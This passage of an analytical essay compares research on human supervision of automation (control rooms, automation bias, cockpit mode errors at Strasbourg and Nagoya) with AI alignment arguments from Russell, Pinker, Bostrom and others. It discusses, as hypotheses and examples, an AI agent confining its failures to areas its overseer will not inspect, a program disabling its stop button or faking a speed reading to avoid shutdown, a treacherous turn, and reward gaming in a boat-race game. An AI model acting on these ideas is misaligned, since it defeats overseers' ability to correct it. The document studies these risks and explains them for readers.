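Her points about vigilance and skill loss fit less well. Copilot made frequent mistakes in those studies, so checking it kept programmers busy, unlike Carol on her quiet night. The studies also don't show what happens to programmers' skills over several years. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the speed comparisons may no longer hold. But as a tool makes fewer mistakes, its users' situation becomes more like Carol's, because they see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them.

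People may also trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

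Their main case is Tesla's Autopilot, which helps steer the car but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently contributed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts, and four months later the regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

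Nothing in this case suggests that the driver had forgotten how to drive, so it is evidence about attention rather than skill. The crashes also cannot show how often drivers step in successfully, because investigators mainly study the times they did not.

Kahn and colleagues also compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. The Army's practices favoured the machine and the Navy's favoured its human operators, and the AEGIS case includes harm caused by a bias against the automation. They compare Airbus with Boeing too, and conclude that different design philosophies carry different risks. They consider automation bias a tractable problem, and recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design and regular reviews of organisational policy. But they conclude that a human in the loop, a person who takes part in the system's operation and can intervene,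 cannot prevent every accident.

Some lawmakers put the burden on the supervisor. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay alert to automation bias. Being aware of a bias is useful, but Mackworth's subjects could not sustain their attention even though they were motivated.

The most direct recent evidence on AI supervision comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, 416 paid raters answered 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model had been deceptive. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Without help, the groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The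 two often made different mistakes, so people could in principle have corrected many of the model's errors.

The researchers then had Sonnet show the raters up to three possible answers with reasons. They put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that the raters would not just pick its top answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent, but on the questions that Sonnet had got wrong when working alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. When Google's Gemini instead split each question into smaller tasks, overall accuracy rose slightly to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Both kinds of help improved accuracy only on questions that the model had already got right.

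Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the help caused the drop. The raters were also crowd workers in sessions estimated to last an hour, not engineers who had supervised the same system for years. The experiment is good evidence that AI advice can reduce the independent judgement that makes a supervisor useful, but it cannot test Bainbridge's claim that skills fade with disuse.

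Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the strongest use of Bainbridge. They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. Users who face a long series of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and they add a danger that Bainbridge's control systems did not pose. Developers often train AI on human feedback. If they count a tired user's quick approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. This would be a form of specification gaming that exploits the supervisor's inattention, and it would make users less careful still.

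Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential", and it remains a hypothesis. Its parts have some support, since users tend to prefer models that agree with them, but the paper does not show the whole loop at work in a deployed product. Much of its evidence about fading skills comes from early studies and users' own reports. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents may be improving too fast for people to adapt.

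Many of their remedies resemble hers, including regular work without AI and rotation between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if reviewers know that some errors are tests and later learn which ones, because they can then judge the agent by its own mistakes.

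### How alignment researchers reached the point

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, seem to have come to the subject by another route. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that developers rely on human judgement at every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. They list five bottlenecks:

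- people's judgements are biased and change with the context
- people hold different values and disagree about them
- they can pay attention to only so much and get through only so much work
- they are not very good at working out what would have happened otherwise
- they struggle to verify work that is beyond their own expertise

Limited attention resembles Bainbridge's point about vigilance, and limited expertise resembles her point about supervisors checking a machine that makes better decisions than they do. Skill loss does not appear as a separate bottleneck, although it would worsen the shortage of expertise.

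Their abstract appeals to the cognitive and social sciences but mentions neither Bainbridge nor research on automation. Three of them also wrote *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal whose short reference list includes work on heuristics and biases but nothing from human factors. The proposal asks how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, which is close to the question Bainbridge asked about operators and computers. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and the proposal traces it to recent work on language models.

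The two literatures are somewhat connected. Voudouris also co-wrote the paper on the experiment with 416 raters, which cites several classic papers on automation bias and complacency and a book that David Woods co-wrote, but not Bainbridge. If the AISI researchers started from the psychology of judgement, their agreement with her is better evidence for her argument than another citation of her five-page paper would be. Their agreement still adds little new data, because their paper, like hers, is mainly an argument.

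### Supervision and purposes

All of this evidence is about whether people can supervise a machine, not what an AI would pursue, so people who disagree about misalignment can still accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, can treat the problems Bainbridge describes as engineering problems with known, if expensive, remedies. Someone who expects AI to develop goals of its own can see the same problems as a reason to doubt that anybody would notice those goals.

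In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, AISI researchers Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Much of the research has no clear standard of success, and people judge it in systematically flawed ways, so human approval does not show that a result is correct.

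How far Bainbridge's pessimism applies to AI depends partly on how much time people have. She ended by saying that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Someone reviewing a research result or a piece of code can often spend a day on it, which Carol could not. Reviewers lose that advantage if AI agents produce work faster than anyone can read it, or if an employer expects fifty approvals an hour.

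AI is also harder to check than the computer in a control room. Bainbridge assumed that designers had fully specified the computer's decisions, so an engineer could examine the rules afterwards even if the operator couldn't during the shift. Developers of a trained model have no such list of rules to examine.

The claim that AI will resist correction needs different evidence. The computer in Carol's plant masked the blocked pipes, but it would have opened the valve the same way if she had been watching closely. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and confine its failures to those areas. Research on tired operators cannot establish whether an agent would do this, but it suggests that an agent could succeed without being very clever.

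## Cockpit automation studies of the 1980s and 1990s

The operators Bainbridge described no longer ran the plant by hand and had little to do until something went wrong. Airline pilots, by contrast, gave instructions to their automation on every flight and trained regularly, but it still surprised them. Researchers studying these surprises found that pilots often misunderstood what they had told the machine to do, or could not tell what it would do next.

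### What a mode is

Airliners such as the Boeing 757 and 737-300 entered service in the 1980s with computer screens in place of many of the old dials, an arrangement pilots called the glass cockpit. The more important change was the flight management system, a set of linked computers that can fly a whole route. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how it works. Pilots type in a route with its altitudes and speeds before or during the flight, and the system follows each target in turn without further instructions. If an air traffic controller changes the plan, the pilots can instead dial a heading, altitude, speed or rate of climb into a separate panel and press a button to make the autopilot follow it.

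A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does with its inputs. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds the rate of climb or descent that the pilot dialled in. In level change mode, it flies to the new altitude at a chosen airspeed and lets the rate of climb or descent vary. Many combinations of modes lie between full automation and flying by hand, and Sarter and Woods found that pilots had the most trouble when switching among them.

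A pilot can change the mode by pressing a button, but the system also changes it automatically. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the climb ends and altitude hold begins. If the airspeed drifts out of its safe range in vertical speed mode, the system switches to level change as a protection, and the aircraft may suddenly climb or descend at a very different rate although nobody has touched the controls. A few letters on one of the displays show which modes are active.

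### Surveys and training sessions

Earl Wiener, the aviation psychologist, surveyed volunteer Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 per cent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. In 1989 he wrote that pilots of glass cockpits most often asked "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

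Ratings like these measure how many pilots feel surprised, but not what surprised them. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then both at Ohio State University, therefore put Wiener's two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and also asked them to describe actual incidents. They sent out 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies, from pilots who had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. Of these, 45 per cent agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. Agreement was 54 per cent among pilots without earlier glass-cockpit experience and 11 per cent, or two of only 19, among those with it.

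The largest group of incidents involved vertical navigation, the mode in which the computer plans the climb and descent. In 25 reports, pilots said that they could not see how the computer calculated the path, so they could not anticipate what it would do. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. A further 54 reports concerned entries that the computer had rejected, mostly because the airline was running three versions of the software that required different formats.

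In one incident, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did so without changing the cruise altitude they had typed into the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed that the descent should begin, it stayed level and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots had worked out the reason and started the descent themselves, the aircraft was too high. The computer put it into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the speed to its upper limit. It seemed to the crew that the automation had failed to descend and then dived, and it had done both because of the altitude entry they had forgotten.

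Sarter also watched ten two-pilot crews converting to the 737-300 during 15 three-hour simulator sessions. The crews learned the basics quickly and had few difficulties with them after the first three stages of training. In the later stages, their mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system fitted together. For example, a pilot could describe what the automatic throttles did in a normal takeoff but had trouble applying this knowledge to an aborted takeoff. Many crews had learned recipes that worked without understanding why they worked.

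The survey and the simulator study cover some of each other's weaknesses. Only 15 per cent of the pilots answered the survey, and those with a striking experience to report may have been more likely to answer. The simulator crews were not self-selected in this way, but they were new to the aircraft. Both groups had the same difficulties, so these were probably not just beginners' mistakes or the complaints of a few dissatisfied pilots. Neither study shows how often surprises occur per flight or how often they are dangerous. Woods and Sarter later reported that these breakdowns happened occasionally in ordinary operations and usually had no significant consequences.

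Other studies tested what pilots notice and understand. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review written for the US Air Force, cites a simulator study in which pilots needed information from one page of the flight computer to detect an error. Nearly a quarter of those who opened the right page still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

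In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots descriptions of events in which automation that was working correctly had surprised a crew, and asked them to explain what had happened. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. For an event in which the aircraft turned sharply towards the radio beam that marks the line of the runway and flew through it, 83 per cent of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. For another, in which the aircraft missed its altitude restrictions in vertical navigation mode, 21 per cent did. Flight hours and experience with automation made no significant difference.

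Mauro and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap. A pilot who made the sharp turn by hand would also overshoot the beam, so the machine's problem is familiar. Pilots have no such comparison for vertical navigation because it depends on calculations they cannot see. Experience would therefore help people predict a machine mainly where it has the same limits as they do.

### Strasbourg, 20 January 1992

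On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain in cloud while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. A commission investigated the accident for nearly two years and set out its findings in the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, and neither had worked with such computer displays before. The captain planned to follow a radio beam that would guide the aircraft both down and sideways, then circle to the other end of the runway. When the controller warned him that he might have to wait for three departing aircraft, he switched to a procedure that led straight to the end of the runway in use. The aircraft was too high and too fast to join the final approach directly, so he planned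 to fly the complete procedure, out from the airport and back, but the controller shortened it by guiding the aircraft with radar. On this approach a beacon supplied the bearing and distance, but the crew had to set the descent themselves. The captain read a 5.5 per cent slope from the chart and correctly converted it to 3.3 degrees.

The A320's autopilot could take a descent instruction as either an angle or a vertical speed. A button in the middle of the control panel switched between the two modes, but both used the same knob and window, further to the right. In angle mode, 3.3 in the window meant a descent of 3.3 degrees, which is about 800 feet a minute at a normal approach speed of, for example, 140 knots. In vertical speed mode, the window showed hundreds of feet a minute, so 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute.

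The two readings differed by a decimal point and by the letters that identified the mode, which were about a third the size of the digits. An identical button right beside the knob changed an altitude reading to metres.

The aircraft began its descent at 18:19:39, at the correct distance from the beacon. About 20 seconds later it was going down at 3,300 feet a minute, almost certainly because the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. Neither pilot commented on the rate of descent. The captain had turned too tightly, and they were busy with the aircraft's position to the left of its course. At 18:20:09 he noticed that the airspeed was high and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why the speed was rising. Near the end of the voice recording, the co-pilot was still commenting on how they were lining up with the beacon. At 18:20:36 an automatic voice announced a height of 200 feet,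 and a second later the aircraft hit the mountain. The autopilot was still on, and the crew had made no attempt to climb.

The instruments had shown the descent, but the scale of the vertical speed indicator ended at 2,000 feet a minute. For about the last 40 seconds the aircraft was descending faster than that, so the needle stayed at the end of the scale and the number next to it was amber. The main flight display drew a white box round a newly engaged mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost straight at it to read the letters. The display also showed the heading, altitude and speed that the crew had selected, but not the vertical target. Its pair of crossed bars would have moved off centre if the aircraft had departed from its instructions, but the aircraft was following them, so the bars stayed centred.

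Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. In the commission's simulation, the alarm sounded 18 seconds before impact, long enough for an average crew to pull up. The commission did not conclude that the alarm would have saved this aircraft, because the older type of system gave false alarms on the approach to Strasbourg, and a crew who had learned to ignore them would probably have ignored the real one.

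The commission could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. It kept three hypotheses:

- The crew believed that they had selected the angle mode, because they had forgotten to switch or had pressed the button for metres by mistake.
- The crew meant to stay in vertical speed mode, but the captain set 33 out of habit because 3.3 was the figure from his briefing.
- The control panel was faulty and passed on the wrong mode or the wrong number.

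It called the first two "quite probable" and the third "not very probable", because operators had recorded this kind of corrupted number in only one panel in 1.4 million hours of A320 flying. It could not demonstrate that the layout of the controls had caused the accident, but it found that the layout made this kind of confusion likely, especially for a crew new to the aircraft. Pilots often made similar mistakes in training, and in two earlier incidents a ground proximity warning had alerted a crew that they were not in the descent mode they thought.

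Some later accounts are simpler. Olson uses Strasbourg as a standard example of mode error, in which the autopilot took an intended angle as a vertical speed. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* gives the same explanation as fact. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary from the RVS research group at Bielefeld University, keeps the uncertainty. The simpler version may well be right, but under the second hypothesis the crew knew which mode they were in and made a mistake with the number. Either mistake counts as a failure of supervision, because in every scenario the crew did not notice the result. The crew's aim was sound in both cases, since 3.3 degrees was the correct slope. The machine acted on a value that nobody had set only under the third hypothesis.

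The accident is also weaker support for the human factors researchers than it looks. The commission listed nine authors whose work had been particularly useful in analysing the crew's behaviour, including Bainbridge and Woods, so its reading of the recorded facts partly reflects the theory that people now use the accident to illustrate.

### Pilots who spoke of the system as an agent

Pilots talked about their automation much as they might about a difficult colleague. Woods and Sarter paraphrase remarks such as "Stop interrupting me while I am busy" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" They also quote Lanir's (1995) joking definition, in which a program counts as an agent if its controls are so baffling that people can only cope by treating it as "a quirky, but powerful, person".

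According to Olson, the co-pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 24 April 1994 accidentally engaged go-around mode, which makes the autopilot climb away from the runway. The pilots still wanted to land, so they pushed the nose down while the autopilot used a different control surface to raise it. On that version of the aircraft, they could not override the autopilot by pushing against it. The nose rose until the aircraft was almost vertical, and it stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

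The automatic system at Nagoya was carrying out a mode that the co-pilot had engaged, though a pilot in that cockpit could reasonably have felt that the machine was fighting back. The crew could have ended the struggle by switching the mode off, but they never worked out what was happening. Nagoya is therefore evidence that an automatic system can defeat its operators' corrections with no aim of its own, so a report that a system resisted correction does not by itself show that it had one.

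Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises were most likely when three conditions came together: the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, its users had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and it gave them weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. They did not explain the surprises by anything the machines wanted. They called machines agents, partners and team members to describe how the work was divided. Woods wrote of "apparently animate, agent-like machines", using "apparently" to indicate that the machines only seemed animate.

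Researchers also noticed that problems with automation came when pilots were busiest. Earl Wiener had used the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that helps most when the crew has little to do and adds work when they are busy. For example, a change of runway shortly before landing can leave the pilots typing into a computer when they most need to watch the aircraft.

To fix this, they proposed fewer modes, and displays that would show what the automation was about to do as well as its present state. They wanted the automation to act like a good human colleague, who would mention that it was getting harder to hold the aircraft steady. They warned that constant messages would be no better than silence. They also argued that users need to be able to redirect the machine as well as see its reasoning. Otherwise they can only change what it does by switching it off and taking over, in the middle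 of a worsening situation and without its help. This argument applies equally to someone supervising an AI agent.

### How far the interface explains the agent

This research suggests a general argument against reading too much into the behaviour of AI systems. A machine follows rules and acts on stored information. Users who cannot see the rules or the information still have to predict what the machine will do, and the easiest way is to ask what it wants, as they would with a person. They then describe it as stubborn or sly. But it seems stubborn because its rules and information are hidden, so a better display should remove that impression without changing the rules.

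For example, the crew that could not start its descent would have had no reason to think the computer was refusing if the display had shown that it was still waiting to reach 31,000 feet, or whatever its exact condition was. People can misread an AI agent in the same way. Suppose someone presses a cancel button and the agent goes on editing their files. It may look as though the agent has defied them, when the button only closed the window and the agent never received an instruction to stop.

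A user's impression that a system has aims of its own is poor evidence that it does, because people form the same impression of autopilots. The impression may still sometimes be right. The harder a system is to understand, the easier it is to imagine an agent that isn't there or to miss one that is.

The comparison is weakest on what people could find out afterwards. Engineers had written the mode logic of an autopilot, so a puzzled pilot's question had an answer that somebody could look up. Looking it up was not always easy, since the logic could fill dozens of pages of diagrams and even its designers found it hard to grasp as a whole. Mauro and colleagues could mark pilots' explanations as correct or wrong only because the right explanation was available.

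Unlike cockpit automation or Bainbridge's control-room computer, a trained AI model has no manual that sets out its policy, the rule that turns what it receives into what it does. Training sets a very large number of numerical weights, which together determine the policy. Researchers can examine the weights and sometimes work out part of it.

The Strasbourg investigators knew how the autopilot would respond to each setting, but they had to infer what the crew had selected and what they believed. An incident seven weeks before the crash was also hard to explain. Another A320 the captain was flying began to descend at 5,000 feet a minute, and he had to override the autopilot. The airline and the manufacturer investigated but could offer only two hypotheses, a gust of wind or his use of the airbrakes. Developers of an AI model can have the opposite problem, since they can keep a full record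 of what the model received and did and still not know why it did it.

A cockpit designer can display the active mode because it is an explicit setting in the software. An AI system's explicit settings can also be displayed, such as which files it may change or whether it has received an order to stop. But any goal it learned in training has no comparable label to display. The interface can show the model's own account of its reasons, but that account is another output of the system the user is trying to check.

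Alignment researchers could have taken several of these points from the cockpit studies, but the similarity alone does not show that they did. There is at least one direct link, since Shi and colleagues cited Woods in 2026. Woods had also applied the same ideas to the Boeing 737 MAX, where the automation acted on a false reading.

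## Alignment writers adopt Wiener's warning and reject the comparison with ordinary machines

An autopilot has no motives, even when pilots feel that it is fighting them, but some writers on AI alignment expect machines that really would work against their operators. They accept Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people must get a machine's purpose right if they will be unable to correct it later. They also argue that a capable machine with the wrong purpose would prevent people from correcting it, which Wiener did not claim. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of this argument, and the psychologist Steven Pinker gave one of the best-known replies.

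### Wiener's sentence without its reason

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it looks for the actions that best achieve it. He co-wrote the textbook that taught a generation of students to build AI this way. Engineers also apply the model outside AI, designing the controls of jumbo jets and insulin pumps to minimise a cost function, which usually measures how far the system has strayed from the desired behaviour. In a Mindscape podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he put thermostats and people on a single continuum, differing mainly in how complicated their surroundings and objectives are. He therefore accepts the comparison with ordinary machines as far as purposes are concerned.

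Russell credits Wiener with finding the flaw in the standard model after Wiener saw Arthur Samuel's checkers program. He quotes Wiener's warning that people had better be sure of the purpose of a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". Russell's quotation uses an ellipsis to omit Wiener's reason for expecting interference to fail, which was that the machine would act too fast and too irrevocably for people to have the data in time to intervene.

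Russell has also given the warning without its condition. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The purpose that we put into the machine*, he told a seminar audience that the purpose has to be the one we desire, "otherwise we're toast". In that form, the warning applies even to machines that people can easily correct.

In the book, however, Russell has his own reason for thinking that people will not be able to adjust a very capable machine. If its objective conflicts with theirs, he expects it to foresee and defeat their attempts to stop it. Wiener's driver hits the wall because the car is too fast for him, but Russell's machine could be beyond correction even if it were slow.

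In *The Purpose Put into the Machine*, a chapter in the 2019 essay collection *Possible Minds*, Stuart Russell calls the problem Wiener raised the source of the existential risk that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others have warned about, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. He acknowledges that Wiener had a different fear in 1950. Wiener thought the machines of the near future were too limited to control the world, and expected powerful people to use them to reduce everyone else to "cogs and levers and rods".

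### From a fixed objective to a disabled stop button

Russell's argument has two steps. The first is that when an objective leaves out something people care about, a machine that optimises it will often push the missing thing to an extreme. His example is a self-driving car told to get to the airport as fast as possible. If it follows this instruction literally, it drives at 180 miles an hour. If its owner adds the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic.

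Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the airport is 30 kilometres away, and the car's program scores each trip as

score = 100 − minutes taken

The passenger cares about time too, but also about danger. She loses 10 points to danger at 90 km/h, and the loss rises with the square of the speed.

| Speed (km/h) | Minutes | Program's score | Cost of danger | Value to the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
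| 60 | 30 | 70 | 4 | 66 |
| 90 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 180 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 50 |

The passenger would choose 90, the best speed for her. The program chooses 180 because that is the car's top speed, and it would choose 250 if the car could go that fast. The score leaves out danger, so nothing counts against going faster. The program has no false beliefs and no ill will. This is the same problem as in Wiener's bottle factory, and an engineer who saw the car drive this way once would fix it.

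The second step is about whether the engineer gets the chance. Suppose the car has a stop button, and the program predicts a 0.4 probability that a frightened passenger will press it. A trip that ends early scores 0, so if the program leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 points. If it can disable the button by adding one minute to the trip, it can expect 89, so a program that maximizes its expected score will disable the button.

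Nobody had to program the car to avoid being stopped. Russell makes the same point with a machine that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He calls staying switched on an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal, and gives money, computing power and knowledge as further examples.

If the engineer forbade the program to touch the button, the program could still show the passenger a false speed, so that she had no reason to press it. The engineer would have to foresee that gap in the rules too.

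The example only works under conditions that ordinary cars don't meet. The program must be able to disable the button, predict what the passenger will do, and compare whole trips by their expected score. An autopilot does not predict when its pilot will disconnect it. Even then, disabling the button is not worth the extra minute if the passenger would press it on fewer than one trip in 90.

Current language models don't fit the example neatly either. Developers choose the rewards used in training, but the finished model acts on whatever tendencies the training produced and does not add up those rewards. The argument about the button applies only to the extent that those tendencies amount to a goal the model pursues over many steps.

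### Russell's remedy

Russell wants to replace the fixed objective. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a 2020 review of *Human Compatible*, explains his proposal that the machine should treat its owner's commands as evidence about what the owner really wants, which it can only estimate. It then has a reason to accept being switched off, because the owner's attempt to switch it off is more evidence of what the owner wants.

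The same car's program now assigns a probability of 0.6 to the passenger being content, which makes the trip worth 90, and 0.4 to her badly wanting to stop, which makes carrying on worth −50. It also predicts that she will press the button only if she wants to stop. Leaving the button alone is still worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, because if she wants to stop she will press it and the value will be 0 instead of −50. Disabling the button loses a point either way, so it is worth 0.6 × 89 − 0.4 × 51 = 33, and the program now does better with a working button.

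The review also points out that the machine has to start with some idea of which preferences are possible. If it never considers that someone might value paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, no amount of evidence will teach it that, but if it considers every conceivable preference, it can hardly learn anything general. Russell acknowledges that no working system solves this. He also worries that such a machine could change what people want, which might be easier than satisfying their existing preferences.

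Another weakness is that Russell's remedy would give the machine a reason to accept correction but would still depend on people to provide it. The program leaves the button alone because it expects the passenger to press it whenever she should. If she has fallen asleep, the program receives the same signal as it would from a contented passenger. Lisanne Bainbridge's work on control rooms gives many reasons to expect that people who supervise a machine that nearly always works will not intervene in time.

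### The boat race and other bad objectives

OpenAI described the standard example of specification gaming in December 2016. The company had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that rewarding points would teach the program to finish. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the program scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

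This is a clear case of a failed purpose. The program responded to its surroundings well enough to time its turns, and the score was exactly what OpenAI had asked for. The researchers saw what was wrong and wrote it up, so the case is no evidence of resistance to correction.

Earlier that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, had classed this kind of failure as an accident and proposed practical research on such accidents. The word is common in ordinary engineering, and it fits the boat. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, later objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. "Accident" is an odd word for the harm caused when developers release a system they suspect has the wrong goal.

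Russell prefers an example from outside the laboratory, the programs that social media companies designed to maximise the chance that a user clicks on an item. He argues that these programs learned to make users' views more extreme, because it is easier to predict what people with more extreme views will click on. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and the dissolution of the social contract.

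The evidence for the effects Russell describes is much weaker than the evidence for the boat. Slate Star Codex cites a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not naturally radicalise viewers. Some critics answer that the YouTube studies tested only the newer version of its program. Nobody disputes that the companies maximised clicks, but that doesn't show that doing so had those effects.

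Russell has a better anecdote in Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a debate transcript. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, had told him that only an extremely stupid person would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. Russell asked about clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using them years ago and, when Russell asked why, said that they were the incorrect objective. A sophisticated company had done what LeCun called stupid, but it had also noticed and changed course, as people who expect ordinary correction to work would predict.

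### An opponent instead of a hazard

Literal-mindedness is one of two arguments against comparing AI with ordinary machines. The other is that AI could react to safeguards, while most of the dangers engineers protect people against do not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research, wrote in 2008 that a machine might harm people without hating or loving them, because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In the paperclip scenario, which he and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, a machine told to make paperclips converts everything it can reach into paperclips and attacks anyone who tries to reprogram it, because reprogramming would mean fewer paperclips.

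Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced what he called the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough. It also stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 magazine extract from his book, illustrates the thesis with the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

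In a report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later contrasted such a machine with an ordinary hazard, nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, he wrote, but it isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up.

This difference affects how safety is calculated. Suppose a plant has two gas alarms, and each misses one leak in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss only one leak in 10,000, and ten years of records can confirm that the system works. Two burglar alarms don't fail independently when a burglar has studied both, because someone clever enough to beat the first has probably prepared for the second. Ten years without a burglary may only mean that nobody has tried. Much of what makes earlier machines reassuring, such as backups, test results and long safety records, depends on nothing deliberately looking for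 gaps.

Not all engineering depends on this, however. Locksmiths, bank auditors and computer security teams design against opponents. If these writers are right, AI safety should borrow less from boiler safety and more from fraud prevention. People could still compare AI with earlier technologies, but they would need to choose different ones.

The harder question is how strong the opponent would be. Russell says that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison leaves out advantages that developers have, at least while the system is on their own computers. They can do something similar to reading AlphaGo's memory, replaying the game from any position and removing its stones, which its opponents could not do.

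He also gave good reasons for caution. In the Future of Life Institute debate he listed the ways Go is easier than real life: the whole board is visible, the rules are known, and a game lasts only a couple of hundred moves. Success at Go therefore does not show that a program could outwit its developers. He thought researchers would eventually remove these restrictions and produce machines that make better decisions than people in every area, but he called this conceivable, "not necessarily" plausible.

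None of these writers had an example of a machine that had resisted correction because it expected to be corrected. Russell's illustration in 2019 was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills four of five astronauts to protect its mission. Some of Wiener's evidence about purposes also came from fables, but he could point to a real program that surprised its maker.

### Would a clever machine misunderstand?

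In his chapter in *Possible Minds*, Pinker calls scenarios about literal-minded machines "self-refuting" because they need two unlikely combinations. People must be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and the AI must be brilliant enough to rewire brains but dim enough to wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In his view, intelligence includes choosing actions that balance conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so a machine that turned the world into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips would not be intelligent.

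Russell replies that a machine can understand a wish without adopting it. In the magazine extract, he made this point against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell agreed that the machine might well understand those problems, but argued that this would not change what it does if its objective gives them no weight.

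A landlord can understand that a rent increase will force a tenant to move and still raise the rent. In the car example, the program could predict that the passenger would press the button only because it understood her, and it used that understanding against her.

Pinker's own position makes Russell's answer hard for him to reject. Pinker answers fears that AI will want to dominate us by arguing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". On this view, intelligence finds the means to goals that come from somewhere else, so a machine can be very good at working out what people mean without having the goal of acting on it. Pinker can't consistently separate intelligence from goals to rule out a machine that wants power, then assume that intelligence includes respect for human wishes.

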